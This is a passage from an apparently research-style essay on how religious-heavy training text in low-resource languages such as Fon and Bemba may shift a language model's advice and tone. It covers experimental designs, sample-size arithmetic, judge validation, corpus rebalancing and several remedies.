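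The formula does not remove differences in competence between the two copies. A copy that has read little except scripture will probably handle everyday language less well, and the English questions will not reveal this. The closest precedent suggests that such differences can be large. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, trained identical models of 1.71 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of English, most of them on a single register. The model trained on narrative did well on questions about social situations but poorly on science, and the one trained on instructions was good at physical reasoning but scored barely above chance on world knowledge. A model trained on the unfiltered mixture outperformed every single-register model. The study tested only abilities, but its design would work for values too.

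Training a third copy on text with a different skew would help to separate effects on values from effects on competence. If one copy is trained mostly on scripture and another mostly on official news, both will lack everyday language, but their advice should differ in ways that reflect their sources. The control text should also match the skewed text in subject and style where possible, as the unscripted newspaper articles did in the Chinese experiment. For scripture, a suitable control might be traditional tales or secular advice columns.

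This experiment is impossible in the languages where it matters most. Fon, for example, has so little secular text that nobody could assemble a balanced mix as large as the skewed one. Researchers would have to take a language with more varied text, such as Swahili, and train on a small, deliberately skewed sample of it. The result would show what a skewed mix can do, though the size of the effect might differ in Fon.

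Computing time is another obstacle. Oepen and colleagues needed about 3,000 GPU hours to train each of their 2.15-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Training three copies at that scale, three times each, would take about 27,000 GPU hours. Continued pretraining of an existing model takes much less time, but it adds the text late, and Minder and colleagues found that late additions did not change their models' value priorities. Continued pretraining might therefore miss an effect that the same text would have if it were included from the start.

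### How many questions the test needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the example, at the usual 5% significance level. If every answer is a yes or a no, the number of independent questions needed in each of the four cells of the table is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / effect²

The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells, where p is the share of answers that advise deferring. V cannot exceed 1, so a cautious researcher would set V to 1, which gives 7.84 / 0.01, or about 780 questions per cell. The rates in the example give a V of 0.965, which requires about 760 questions per cell.

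Asking a model the same question ten times does not produce ten independent answers. At a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness from a model's word choice, the answers would be practically identical. Paraphrasing the question helps only a little, because if the answer to one wording of a dilemma favours the elder, the answer to the next usually will too. If answers to different wordings of a dilemma have a correlation of 0.5, 78 dilemmas in ten wordings each provide as much information as 780 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 140, independent questions.

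*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. It handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, so that all versions of a question stay together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also adjusts for repeated samples and calculates how many questions a test needs.

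Giving both copies the same questions reduces the number of questions the test needs. Some dilemmas get the same advice from almost any model, and comparing the copies question by question removes this shared variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons. If the two copies' answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, about 390 questions per cell would be enough.

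Each mix needs several training runs, because two copies trained on the same mix will still differ a little if they read it in a different order. Asking the models more questions can't correct for this. The repeated runs also provide a null test, because a method that reports drift between two copies trained on the same mix is too sensitive. As a positive control, researchers could deliberately train one copy to preach and discard any method that fails to detect the preaching.

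### Measuring wording and register

Phrase statistics are the easiest way to look for contamination. They compare how often words and phrases from the source occur in the two copies' answers, using the log-likelihood ratio that the Yucatec Maya thesis applied to translations. They can miss isolated errors and cannot detect a change in values. They also need ordinary conversation for comparison, or a customary blessing will look like contamination.

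A register classifier can detect a sermon that contains no biblical phrases. *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024) describes the classifier behind the HPLT register labels. The classifier's F1 ranged from 51% to 82% on languages absent from its training set. Performance rose above 90% when the team removed documents with uncertain labels, which suggests that many errors involve texts that are hard for anyone to classify.

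Chatbot answers may be even harder to classify. The classifier learned from web pages, typically 400 to 600 tokens long, while an answer about a quarrel may be three sentences that mix sympathy, instructions and a proverb. In languages the classifier does not cover, such as Fon, native speakers could label a few hundred answers and researchers could train a small classifier on them, though it might learn to recognise the subject instead of the style.

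### Asking native speakers

Native speakers can judge both tone and advice in a blind paired comparison, which shows them the two copies' answers to the same question in random order. They should answer separate questions about which reply sounds more like a sermon, which advises more deference, and which they would rather receive. A single question about quality would combine these judgments, and a devout rater might score the more sermon-like reply higher.

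Native speakers can disagree when they rate text, even in a language with good resources. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had three native speakers of Estonian rate 100 customer-service dialogues. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Raters would probably disagree more about deference.

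The results also depend on who the raters are. Raters recruited through a church or a Bible translation office may find a scriptural tone normal, while students in the capital may find it comical. Researchers should say who the raters were and report disagreement between groups, because an average could hide it. A paired comparison shows how often raters think one copy sounds more like a sermon than the other, but not how much more.

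### Writing the moral dilemmas

Dilemmas written in the target language avoid translation and can include details that matter locally, such as who inherits land or who may speak first to an elder. Dilemmas are also less sensitive to wording than questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested models in English and found that rewording the prompt changed scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3% on average but decisions in realistic scenarios by 2.5%. *GYROval* cites a comparison of 56 models in which habits of answering, such as a tendency to agree, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in questionnaire answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people.

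Dilemmas do not completely remove these habits. Huang and colleagues found that models favoured "no" over "yes" in every language when answering plain questions. Asking each question both ways and averaging the results corrects for this. If a model condemns an act 50% of the time when asked "Was it wrong?" and 72% of the time when asked "Was it right?", its average rate of condemnation is 61%, and its preference for "no" shifts each figure 11 points from that average. The preference in the study also averaged 11 points, which is larger than the 10-point effect in the worked example. The habit cancels out if both copies share it, but a different mix of training text could change it.

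Multiple-choice answers are easy to score but can be misleading. On the same 59 Igbo questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. A user who asks for advice gets an explanation, so at least some of the dilemmas should require a written answer.

However, dilemmas written separately in each language are not strictly comparable. An English version of a dispute over a Fon inheritance may puzzle an English reader, and the model's answer may change for that reason. This matters less in the two-copy experiment, because both copies answer the same questions in each language, but it is a serious problem when comparing languages using a single model.

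### Testing before and after post-training

Running the tests before and after post-training shows whether post-training removes an effect, hides it or leaves it unchanged. If the copies differ by 0.20 before and 0.12 after, post-training has removed part of the difference. If they differ only after, the cause may be an interaction between pretraining and post-training.

A model that has only been through pretraining may follow a dilemma with another dilemma instead of answering it. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing two possible replies, one advising the user to defer and the other to negotiate, and comparing the probabilities the model gives them. They should use the same method after post-training, since a change of method could be mistaken for a change in the model's values. The replies must also be equally formal, or a model trained on scripture may give one a higher probability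 because of its style.

### How far to trust a model judge

Paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge, often without checking it properly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers that did this in multilingual or low-resource work. Eight did not compare the judge with any human or reference answers, and three of those eight used the judge on text in low-resource languages. Other papers checked the judge in only some of their languages. None of the 33 covered an Indigenous American or Pacific language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá.

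The best-known test of consistency, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), gave five LLM judges the same correct answers in up to 25 languages. Kappa between a judge's verdicts in different languages averaged about 0.3, and consistency was worst in low-resource languages. But kappa exaggerates the problem here. Because all the answers were correct, a good judge would accept nearly all of them, and kappa can then be very low even if the verdicts rarely differ. On one task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. The judges were also older models.

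The Igbo study shows that a model can be a reliable judge of one quality and a poor judge of another. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely with the linguist on how well the answers were written (kappa 0.83), but not on whether they were true to Igbo culture (kappa below 0.12), where it scored them much too highly. Uzor and colleagues had only one human rater, so they could not tell how much of the disagreement came from the linguist's own views. But the linguist found most of the answers false, and a judge that gives high scores to fluent but made-up answers would be a poor guide to whether advice suits a community.

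Judges can also score too low. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring, GPT-5.2 generally gave lower scores than native speakers in ten African languages. The gaps were larger in Yorùbá and Zulu than in Amharic, Somali and Oromo. A correction made for one language or judge may therefore make scores less accurate for another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers must validate both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language.

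Narrow questions, such as "Does this reply tell the user to obey her brother?", seem to work better than broad ones, such as "Is this reply culturally appropriate?" Huang and colleagues asked their judge only whether a reply called an act right or wrong, and native readers agreed with it on 95.5% of 400 replies in four languages. Those languages have plenty of text, but narrow questions probably work better in languages with less text too.

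If the judge is equally harsh on both copies in the target language, the harshness cancels out in the two-copy experiment, but random errors make the effect look smaller. Suppose a judge labels 80% of answers correctly in the target language and 95% in English, whichever label is right. The differences in the worked example shrink from 0.12 to 0.072 and from 0.02 to 0.018, so the measured effect is 0.054 instead of 0.10. Detecting it would take about 2,700 questions per cell. A judge that mistakes a blessing for advice to obey causes a worse problem, because it labels a change in register as a change in values.

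Chung and Freienthal recommend checking a judge against about 100 examples labelled by native speakers. They report that a judge's ranking of six models by grammar was stable across Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, but its ranking by coherence was not. Their average coherence scores put the models in nearly the same order in all three languages, though, so the evidence that the coherence ranking is unstable is weak. The recommendation is still sensible. If a judge agrees with speakers on 80 of 100 examples, its true rate of agreement probably lies between about 71% and 87%. A sample of that size is therefore large enough to reject a bad judge, but too small to correct a mediocre judge's scores accurately.

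### Removing one source at a time from a Pashto corpus

A small experiment on Pashto is a practical template. For *PashtoCorp*, Rahman (2026) collected 1.25 billion words of Pashto from 39 sources. He continued pretraining XLM-R, a model that fills in missing words, on a sample of the whole corpus. He then repeated the training six times, leaving out a different group of sources each time. The table shows the results for five of the six groups. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen Pashto, so lower is better. The last column gives the F1 score for finding names of people, places and organisations.

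| Group removed | Share of documents | Perplexity | F1 for names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.06 | 19.6% |
| Web crawls | 52% | 6.58 | 18.9% |
| Wikipedia | 0.7% | 6.41 | 10.3% |
| PDF books and reports | 0.6% | 6.38 | 12.9% |
| Afghan news sites | 5% | 6.31 | 21.5% |
| News radio | 38% | 6.20 | 13.0% |

Rahman concludes that Wikipedia is the most important source for finding names, since removing it cut the score by almost half. The experiment is too weak to support this. He trained the full-corpus model for 750 steps and the others for only 400, so a lower score may reflect less training. He also ran each version only once, and elsewhere in the paper the full-corpus model's score with 100 training sentences varies from 21.0% in one set of runs to 39.4% in another.

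Training also used very little Wikipedia text. At 32 passages per step, a 400-step run covers 12,800 passages, and Wikipedia supplies about 1% of the corpus's words. If the sample was representative, removing Wikipedia changed only about 140 passages, which are unlikely to have made such a large difference.

The method is still useful because it changes one source and keeps the language the same. The news radio group is especially relevant to state media. Two broadcasters funded by the US government, Azadi Radio and Voice of America, supply about a third of the documents in the corpus. A follow-up could train a text-generating model with and without their documents, replace the missing text with an equal amount from other sources, and repeat each run at least three times. After identical post-training, the researchers could ask each model in Pashto about American policy and the Afghan government.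 They could also ask about family quarrels, to see whether the news text affects answers outside politics.

Such a project need not be expensive. Rahman's 750-step run took 158 minutes on an Apple M4 chip without a separate graphics card. A model large enough to give advice would need more computing power, but a university department could manage continued pretraining on a few million words.

### A cheaper test without retraining

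People who cannot retrain a model can still look for a pattern that the rival causes would not produce. The best comparison is between languages with similar amounts of text but different sources. Fon and Santali, a language of India, would make a good pair, since both have very little web text but Fon's is mostly religious and Santali's mostly from Wikipedia. A test could proceed as follows:

1. Native speakers of each language write dilemmas in which the user can either defer or negotiate. Half concern subjects that scripture often covers, such as marriage, illness and inheritance, and half concern subjects it hardly covers, such as phone contracts and football clubs.
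2. The researchers turn off web search, so that the model cannot draw on retrieved pages, and ask each question in both wordings.
3. They ask the model to restate each dilemma in English, and a bilingual speaker removes those it has misunderstood.
4. They record the language in which the model reasons, where it is visible, because Li and colleagues found that this affects moral verdicts separately from the language of the question.
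5. Native speakers label the advice without knowing which model wrote it. A model judge takes over only if it agrees with them on about 100 examples.
6. The researchers repeat the test on models from several developers, including an open one such as Apertus, which they can also test before post-training.

If scripture is responsible, advice to defer should be more common on subjects it covers than on others, and the difference should be larger in Fon than in Santali. If the model is poor at both languages, its answers should be erratic on all subjects in both. Limited post-training should also affect both languages, since neither is likely to have many examples of assistant answers.

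Real differences between the two communities are harder to rule out, because Fon speakers may think marriage calls for more deference than a phone contract does. Asking speakers what they would advise provides a baseline. Adding Dyula would also help, because its speakers are mostly Muslim and so are an unlikely source of Christian assumptions.

With 200 dilemmas for each kind of subject in each language, this test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.20. It would usually miss a difference of 0.10, so failing to detect one would not show that the sources have no influence.

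## How to correct the effect, and towards what

Before correcting the effect, developers have to decide what the model should be like in the low-resource language. It could have the same character as in every other language, match the values that surveys find among the speakers, or follow the wishes of the language community. If a test finds that a model trained on skewed text recommends deference more often than a copy trained on balanced text, that does not show the balanced copy is right, because the developers chose the balance.

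### One character in every language

Developers who give a model the same character in every language treat its users equally. A nurse who asks about a drug dose in Bemba should get the same care, and the same honesty about what the model does not know, as one who asks in English. People who speak both languages should not have to work out which one gets them better advice. This target is also fairly easy to check, since developers can compare answers in other languages with the English ones.

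Developers have shaped models' character mainly in English. If they make a Bemba assistant match that character, they may only replace the influence of Bible translators with that of English-language writers. Giving the same answer in every language can also be wrong. The models that Waight and colleagues tested usually gave the American age for a childhood vaccination, whatever the language of the question, which was bad advice wherever the local schedule differed.

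A defender could reply that a character is more than a list of answers. A doctor who moves from Boston to Zambia will give different advice about fevers and remain the same person. This comparison works for malaria, but less well for the woman whose brother has not spoken to her since they divided their father's land. It doesn't settle whether an adviser should respect the brother's seniority as a local fact or question it as a rule.

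### The surveyed values of speakers

A good survey represents people much better than a web crawl does. For the Pew surveys that Shankar and colleagues used, interviewers went to households in randomly chosen places, and Pew weighted the answers to correct for who responded. These samples include people who have never posted anything online in their language.

Percentages are harder to turn into advice. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of speakers think a younger sister should defer to her elder brother about land. A model could match them by telling seven women in ten to defer and the other three to negotiate, but then each woman's advice would depend on chance. It could tell all ten to defer, as if every speaker agreed. Or it could tell each woman that most people around her will probably expect her to defer, that many would not, and what she could lose either way. The last answer is the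 most useful, but it treats the survey as information about her neighbours and not as a standard for the model's own values.

A model that matches public opinion may also reproduce the public's prejudices. In tests of stereotyping, Shankar and colleagues found that models rated negative descriptions of groups such as Sunni and Shia Muslims as more plausible than positive ones. They think this probably reflects stereotypes in online text, among other causes. If most people in a country shared such a stereotype, the goal of matching survey results would give developers no reason to correct it.

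The target is also hard to measure reliably. Shankar and colleagues cite work in which a model's measured agreement with a population reversed when researchers changed the prompt format or the choice of questions. Most national surveys report results by country, which is little help for a language that a minority speaks.

### The wishes of the language community

A community can decide matters that opinion surveys rarely cover, such as whether developers may use a missionary translation, or whether the language should be in a chatbot at all. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, the study of Guinea-Bissau Creole, urges researchers to ask speakers whether and how they want their language represented in digital tools. The team shares its data only with academic researchers who request it, partly to keep it out of large multilingual models whose makers have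 not obtained consent. The Yucatec Maya speakers in the survey described earlier also worried about who controls their data.

It is hard to decide who speaks for a community, since a bishop, a language academy, a student group and emigrants abroad may all claim to. Elders at a consultation might well want an assistant that tells younger sisters to defer, and a woman asking it about a land quarrel is unlikely to have been consulted. A community has a strong claim to decide how outsiders use its stories and recordings, but a much weaker one to decide what advice a member receives in private.

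### Shared faith in Bemba

Religious sites supply nearly all the web text in Bemba. Because most Bemba speakers are Christian, scripture could seem to represent them fairly well, and the model could seem to need no correction.

Even devout Christians do not use biblical language when they shop or text their relatives. A Bible translation has a formal style and covers subjects such as shepherds, kings and vineyards. Even if many Bemba speakers own a Bible, a model trained mainly on that text in Bemba has had few examples of how they talk.

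Scripture is also a poor sample of speakers' judgments. Christians who read the same verses disagree about divorce, debt and obedience, and sometimes the text contains no ruling. In Luke's Gospel, a man asks Jesus to tell his brother to share an inheritance with him, and Jesus declines to act as judge. A Bemba family with the same quarrel would also draw on custom, law and experience, which are not in the verse.

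Religious text can also come from a denomination that most speakers do not belong to. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, while most other churches accept them. If much of the Bemba text came from the Witnesses, a model could sound suitably Christian and still misrepresent what most Bemba Christians think about medicine.

Because of the shared faith, the model would sound less like an ordinary Bemba speaker if developers removed every blessing from its answers. They would do better to add everyday Bemba than to remove religion.

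### What OpenAI's published rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks its instructions by authority. The lowest level is guidelines, defaults that the context can override without an explicit request. OpenAI promises that localisation in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, will never override anything above this level, except to comply with the law. It encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principle but does not require them to, so another company's health app in Bemba could depart from it.

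OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localisation to change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of its facts. The company was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that used local curricula and teaching methods.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adds defaults on following relevant social norms and supporting human agency, and removes much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says that the "red-line" principles, which include the promise about localisation, are unchanged.

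The rules are fairly clear about facts and tone, but less so about advice on a family quarrel. In the land case, the two new defaults could conflict, because a local norm may favour the brother while human agency means helping the woman choose for herself. Mowshowitz quotes a passage that favours letting her choose, under which the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. A model that assumed she wanted to defer because she wrote in Bemba would make this mistake.

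The promise also covers deliberate localisation, not drift, which is an accident of training. A company could follow its localisation policy perfectly and still release a model whose values change with the language. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. A localisation policy can miss differences like those Waight and colleagues found between Chinese and English answers about China's government.

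The three targets are easier to reconcile if each applies to a different part of an answer. Facts, safety warnings and honesty should be the same in every language, except for local facts such as a vaccination schedule. Speakers of the language are the best judges of tone. On a contested family question, a model can use surveys to help describe what people nearby are likely to expect, without recommending it.

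### Rebalancing 10 million tokens

Whichever target they choose, developers with mostly religious text will probably want more everyday text. Suppose a language has 10 million tokens of text, 95% of them religious. The table shows three ways to reach an even split.

| Method | Religious tokens read | Other tokens read | Total read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard 9 million religious tokens | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 1 million |
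| Read the other text 19 times | 9.5 million | 9.5 million (0.5 million distinct) | 19 million |
| Find 9 million new tokens | 9.5 million | 9.5 million | 19 million |

Discarding text is free, but it removes 90% of the model's evidence about the language. Verses still teach grammar and common words, which is probably why adding them to a dictionary and tales improved the Guarani Mbya translator. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* compared ways of balancing two religious sources, the Bible and the Jehovah's Witnesses' *Watchtower* magazine. The translation models did poorly when the team cut the Bible text to the size of the *Watchtower* text, and better when the team instead repeated the *Watchtower* text until it was as long as the Bible text. Using all of both sources without balancing them gave the highest average score, though results varied widely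 between runs.

Repetition keeps all the text, but its benefit falls quickly after about four readings, far fewer than the 19 here. The model would probably memorise much of the half million tokens. If those tokens were mostly health leaflets, stray phrases about handwashing might appear in its answers instead of verses.

Developers can combine the two methods, as long as the model trains on each non-religious token 19 times as often, on average, as on each religious one. For example, it could train on the non-religious text four times and on only 2 million of the religious tokens, once each. Training would then use 4 million tokens in total and leave 7.5 million religious tokens unused.

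New text avoids both problems but takes a lot of work. At two tokens per word, 9 million tokens are 4.5 million words, which would take someone writing 1,000 words a day 4,500 days, or about 20 working years. Transcribing speech could be faster. At 150 words a minute, 500 hours of conversation contain as many words. If each hour takes ten hours to transcribe, the work would take a little under three working years. Conversation also contains the jokes, interruptions and advice between relatives that scripture lacks, but the speakers have to consent and the transcribers have to remove private details.

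An even split could make a large difference on subjects that scripture covers. Suppose a question about an inheritance is five times more likely to appear in conversation than in scripture, and that all the non-religious text is conversation. Under the mixture formula given earlier, scripture's weight after the question would fall from 79% with the original mix to 17% with the even one. The formula leaves out what the model has learned from other languages, so the real change could be much smaller.

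### Labelling documents by source

To reweight a corpus, developers have to know which documents are religious. The HPLT register classifier does not cover Bemba, so for that language they would have to rely on a list of religious websites instead.

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, show that it is easy to keep a source label on every document, though they used the labels to select good text, not to balance domains. They merged public web collections in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, recorded which collection each document came from, and kept only documents that appeared in at least two, on the theory that independent teams tend to agree on good text. A model trained on the Arabic selection scored 4.5% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the best single Arabic collection. A model trained on the Turkish selection beat one trained on FineWeb2 by 5.5%.

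In a low-resource language, this method could make the skew worse, because a Bible site that has been online for years is likely to be in every collection, while a local newspaper's page may be in only one. The method also removed 82% of the Arabic tokens. Arabic still had 54 billion left, but the same cut would leave too little text in a language with 10 million.

One of the Arabic collections came from PDF files, and 98.5% of its documents remained after the team removed duplicates across all the collections, so web crawls seem to miss most of this text. If the same is true of Bemba, PDFs of schoolbooks, health leaflets and court judgments could provide secular text at a much lower cost than new writing.

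### A few hundred sentences in Guinea-Bissau Creole

An addition much smaller than an even split can change a translator's output. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* presents about 38,600 sentences in Guinea-Bissau Creole, which has about 350,000 native speakers and 1.5 million second-language speakers, with English and Portuguese translations. More than three-quarters of the sentences came from the Bible and most of the rest from *Watchtower*. Only 1,603 came from a dictionary, whose example sentences are about everyday subjects such as food, family and work.

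The team kept 1,000 of the dictionary sentences for testing. They trained translation models from scratch in both directions between the Creole and each of the other two languages, five times per direction. With only the religious text, the average BLEU score on the test was 4.2 out of 100. Adding 300 to 600 dictionary sentences, sometimes repeated, raised the scores by 4.0 to 6.7 points. The 600 sentences made up less than 2% of the training examples.

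The best results came from using each of the 600 sentences five times, which brought them to about 8% of the examples. With ten repetitions, scores began to fall in most directions.

The type of text mattered too. A list of 1,983 single words and a set of 219 sentences about how the Witnesses use donations made little difference on their own. The donation articles discuss some general subjects, such as technology, but are unlike the dictionary's short example sentences. When the team combined all the sources and used the 600 sentences five times, the average score reached 11.9.

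Speakers might not notice the improvement. In each direction, a native speaker rated 25 translations from the translators trained with the dictionary sentences and 25 from those trained without them, and the average ratings were nearly the same. The researchers suspect that both sets of translations were still too poor for a person to see a difference. The translators may also have mainly learned the dictionary's style, which would raise their BLEU scores because the test sentences came from the same book.

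The study looked at wording in small translation systems, so it cannot show whether a few hundred sentences would change an assistant's judgments. But it suggests that collecting text similar to what users will ask about is useful. For improving family advice in Bemba, a few hundred real family conversations may help more than a much larger mixture of secular pages.

### Synthetic and translated text

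Developers who cannot collect enough text often generate it. McGiff and Nikolov (2025), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 54 studies of text generation in low-resource languages. The methods included altering existing text to make new examples, training on several languages together, and back-translation, which makes extra sentence pairs by machine-translating text that exists in only one language. McGiff and Nikolov asked how much such methods improve the quality of the output, which is a separate question from whether they change its values.

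Some of these methods cannot correct a domain skew. Swapping words in Bible verses, or translating the verses into English to make new pairs, produces more training examples, but they are still scripture and include no conversations.

A language model can write about new subjects if it knows the language well enough. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) tested a way to help models that don't know the language well enough. In each of six South-East Asian languages, a native speaker wrote 40 sentences and five paragraphs. For each new text, the team gave a model three of these examples and 300 words from a dictionary, and asked it to write something using whichever words fitted.

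The table shows how fluent two speakers found the 15-word sentences, on a scale of 1 to 5. The scores are averages for three inexpensive commercial models.

| Language | Topic only | With examples | With examples and dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.91 |
| Vietnamese | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.02 |
| Javanese | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Minangkabau | 3.56 | 3.79 | 4.02 |
| Acehnese | 2.85 | 3.24 | 3.89 |
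| Hitu | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.87 |

Dictionary words helped most in the languages the models knew least, but reduced fluency in Vietnamese and Javanese. The Vietnamese dictionary contained uncommon words and lacked some everyday ones. The Javanese dictionary mainly described the variety spoken in Yogyakarta, and the speaker who checked the text used another dialect. Even in Hitu, where the gain was large, the sentences were still far from fluent.

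Developers could not rely on a model to remove the bad sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Hitu texts 1.19 points too high on average, and its ratings correlated only weakly with the speakers' (0.15). It is also uncertain whether developers could generate enough text. At two tokens per word, nine million tokens would take about 300,000 sentences of 15 words. The team's largest test generated only 1,000 sentences with each kind of prompt, and phrases were already becoming more repetitive.

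Text like this can carry assumptions from English even though nobody translated it. The words come from a dictionary, but a commercial model generates the actions that the sentences describe. Sinanta and colleagues had no reliable word counts for most of these languages, so they assumed that each word was as common as its English equivalent is in books. A food or ceremony that English books seldom mention would therefore appear rarely. They excluded words whose English equivalent had no count, which could remove some of the most local vocabulary.

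Machine-translated English documents would carry over even more, including their characters, quarrels and advice. Developers who want a model to have the same character in every language may welcome text that brings its Bemba answers closer to its English ones. For developers who want the model to reflect Bemba speakers, such text would replace a religious skew with an English one that is harder to detect, because mentions of work and school would not seem odd. Sinanta and colleagues did not train a model on their text, so its effect on values is untested.

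### Preference data in the language

Developers can also change post-training instead of the corpus. For preference data, native speakers choose the better of two answers to the same question, and developers train the model to favour the kind of answers they choose. This can change both the model's wording and its judgments, because speakers respond to both.

Asking speakers to choose between answers can also mix up register and advice. If the warmer of two answers also advises deference, speakers who choose it for its warmth will teach the model to advise deference. Developers can avoid this by writing some pairs that give the same advice in different registers and others that give different advice in the same register. The model could then give the woman with the land quarrel a blessing without telling her to obey her brother.

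Evidence from larger languages suggests that post-training can affect judgments. In the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues, state news had less effect when the later instruction data was in Chinese instead of English. The Chinese data was translated and not designed to correct the bias, so examples written originally in the language for that purpose might do more. Maiya and colleagues also changed an assistant's revealed preferences through post-training. But Shankar and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback preserved the original model's biases, including gender bias.

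These experiments do not show how much preference training would reduce fluency in a language like Bemba. Translated examples are probably the greater risk, because the model learns to imitate their stilted phrasing. Examples that speakers write themselves should improve fluency, but they take much longer to produce.

### Adjusting the persona inside the model

Researchers can weaken a trait by changing a model's internal activity while it writes. The simplest form is:

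h′ = h − α · v

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the direction associated with the trait, and α sets the strength of the change. Researchers find a direction for rudeness by comparing rude and polite answers. A team could find one for preaching in the same way, by comparing the model's answers as a preacher with its answers as a plain adviser. Both answers in each pair should give the same advice, or the direction would include the preacher's views as well as his style.

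This method can change judgments as well as wording, since Anthropic has used it on traits such as sycophancy. Shankar and colleagues mention FairSteer, a 2025 method that corrects bias in a similar way without retraining. But Anthropic also found that suppressing a trait after training made the model less capable, which would be a serious problem for a model that already struggles with Bemba.

A direction found in English may also work badly in another language. Yoo and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.378 between the directions for the assistant persona in Swahili and English. If developers pushed the model one unit along the English direction, it would move 0.38 units along the Swahili direction and about 0.93 units perpendicular to it. In Spanish, where the similarity was 0.911, the perpendicular movement would be about 0.41 units. The perpendicular movement in Swahili might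 do nothing, or it might make the text worse. Developers would need to find the direction in the target language, using questions that native speakers have checked.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is an instruction to the assistant. A developer could address its wording by telling it to use religious language only if the user does, and its judgment by telling it to set out at least two courses of action in any family dispute. Anyone can change the instruction in a minute, and a speaker of the language can read it and object to it.

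The results so far are mixed. Shankar and colleagues conclude that prompting in the local language and describing the user's background narrow but do not close the gaps between models and public opinion. Telling a model how to act, such as by offering two options, seems safer than telling it who to be, such as a native speaker. Asking the model to play a native speaker made its advice less practical in Won and Hu's tests and may lead it to act out a stereotype.

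How much fluency the model loses depends on what the prompt contains. A short instruction may have little effect. But when Sinanta and colleagues added 300 dictionary words to a prompt that already contained examples, the rating of Vietnamese paragraphs fell from 4.5 to 3.5. Examples written by native speakers, without the dictionary words, usually improved fluency in the less-resourced languages.

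### Editing and filtering the answers

A second model can rewrite an answer before the user sees it. In *Context Volume Drives Performance*, Setiawan, Merx and Lau (2026) tried this on translation from English into Dhao, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 5,000 speakers. They trained a translator on the New Testament and tested it on the first 500 verses of Genesis. Gemini 2.5 Flash then corrected each draft, using a word list and similar sentences from the New Testament and a grammar book.

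The team scored translations with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference in its short sequences of characters and words. The translator scored 36.2 on unseen New Testament verses and 27.1 on Genesis, which editing raised to 35.2. Many drafts had failed badly, for instance by repeating a phrase endlessly, and the editor removed the repetition.

Most of the improvement came from the retrieved examples. Without them, editing raised the score only to 27.9, and Gemini scored 18.8 when it translated Genesis directly. The model evidently had little ability in Dhao and depended on the material the team supplied. Examples from the New Testament alone worked nearly as well as examples from both the New Testament and the grammar book.

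This remedy improved fluency, but the test text was still scripture, so the result is little evidence of fluency in everyday Dhao. An editor that borrows phrasing from the New Testament could add biblical wording to a secular answer. It would need examples of ordinary conversation to remove a sermon's tone, and Dhao lacks them. The study also did not test the model's judgments, since a translation takes its content from the original.

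A filter is simpler than an editor because it only blocks or flags answers that contain certain words. If contamination is rare, many of the answers it flags would be clean. In the Guarani Mbya test, at most 14 of 300 translations contained biblical contamination. A filter that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 13 contaminated translations and 14 clean ones. False alarms would probably be more common in Bemba, where blessings are part of ordinary speech. A filter for religious words would also miss judgments expressed in everyday language.
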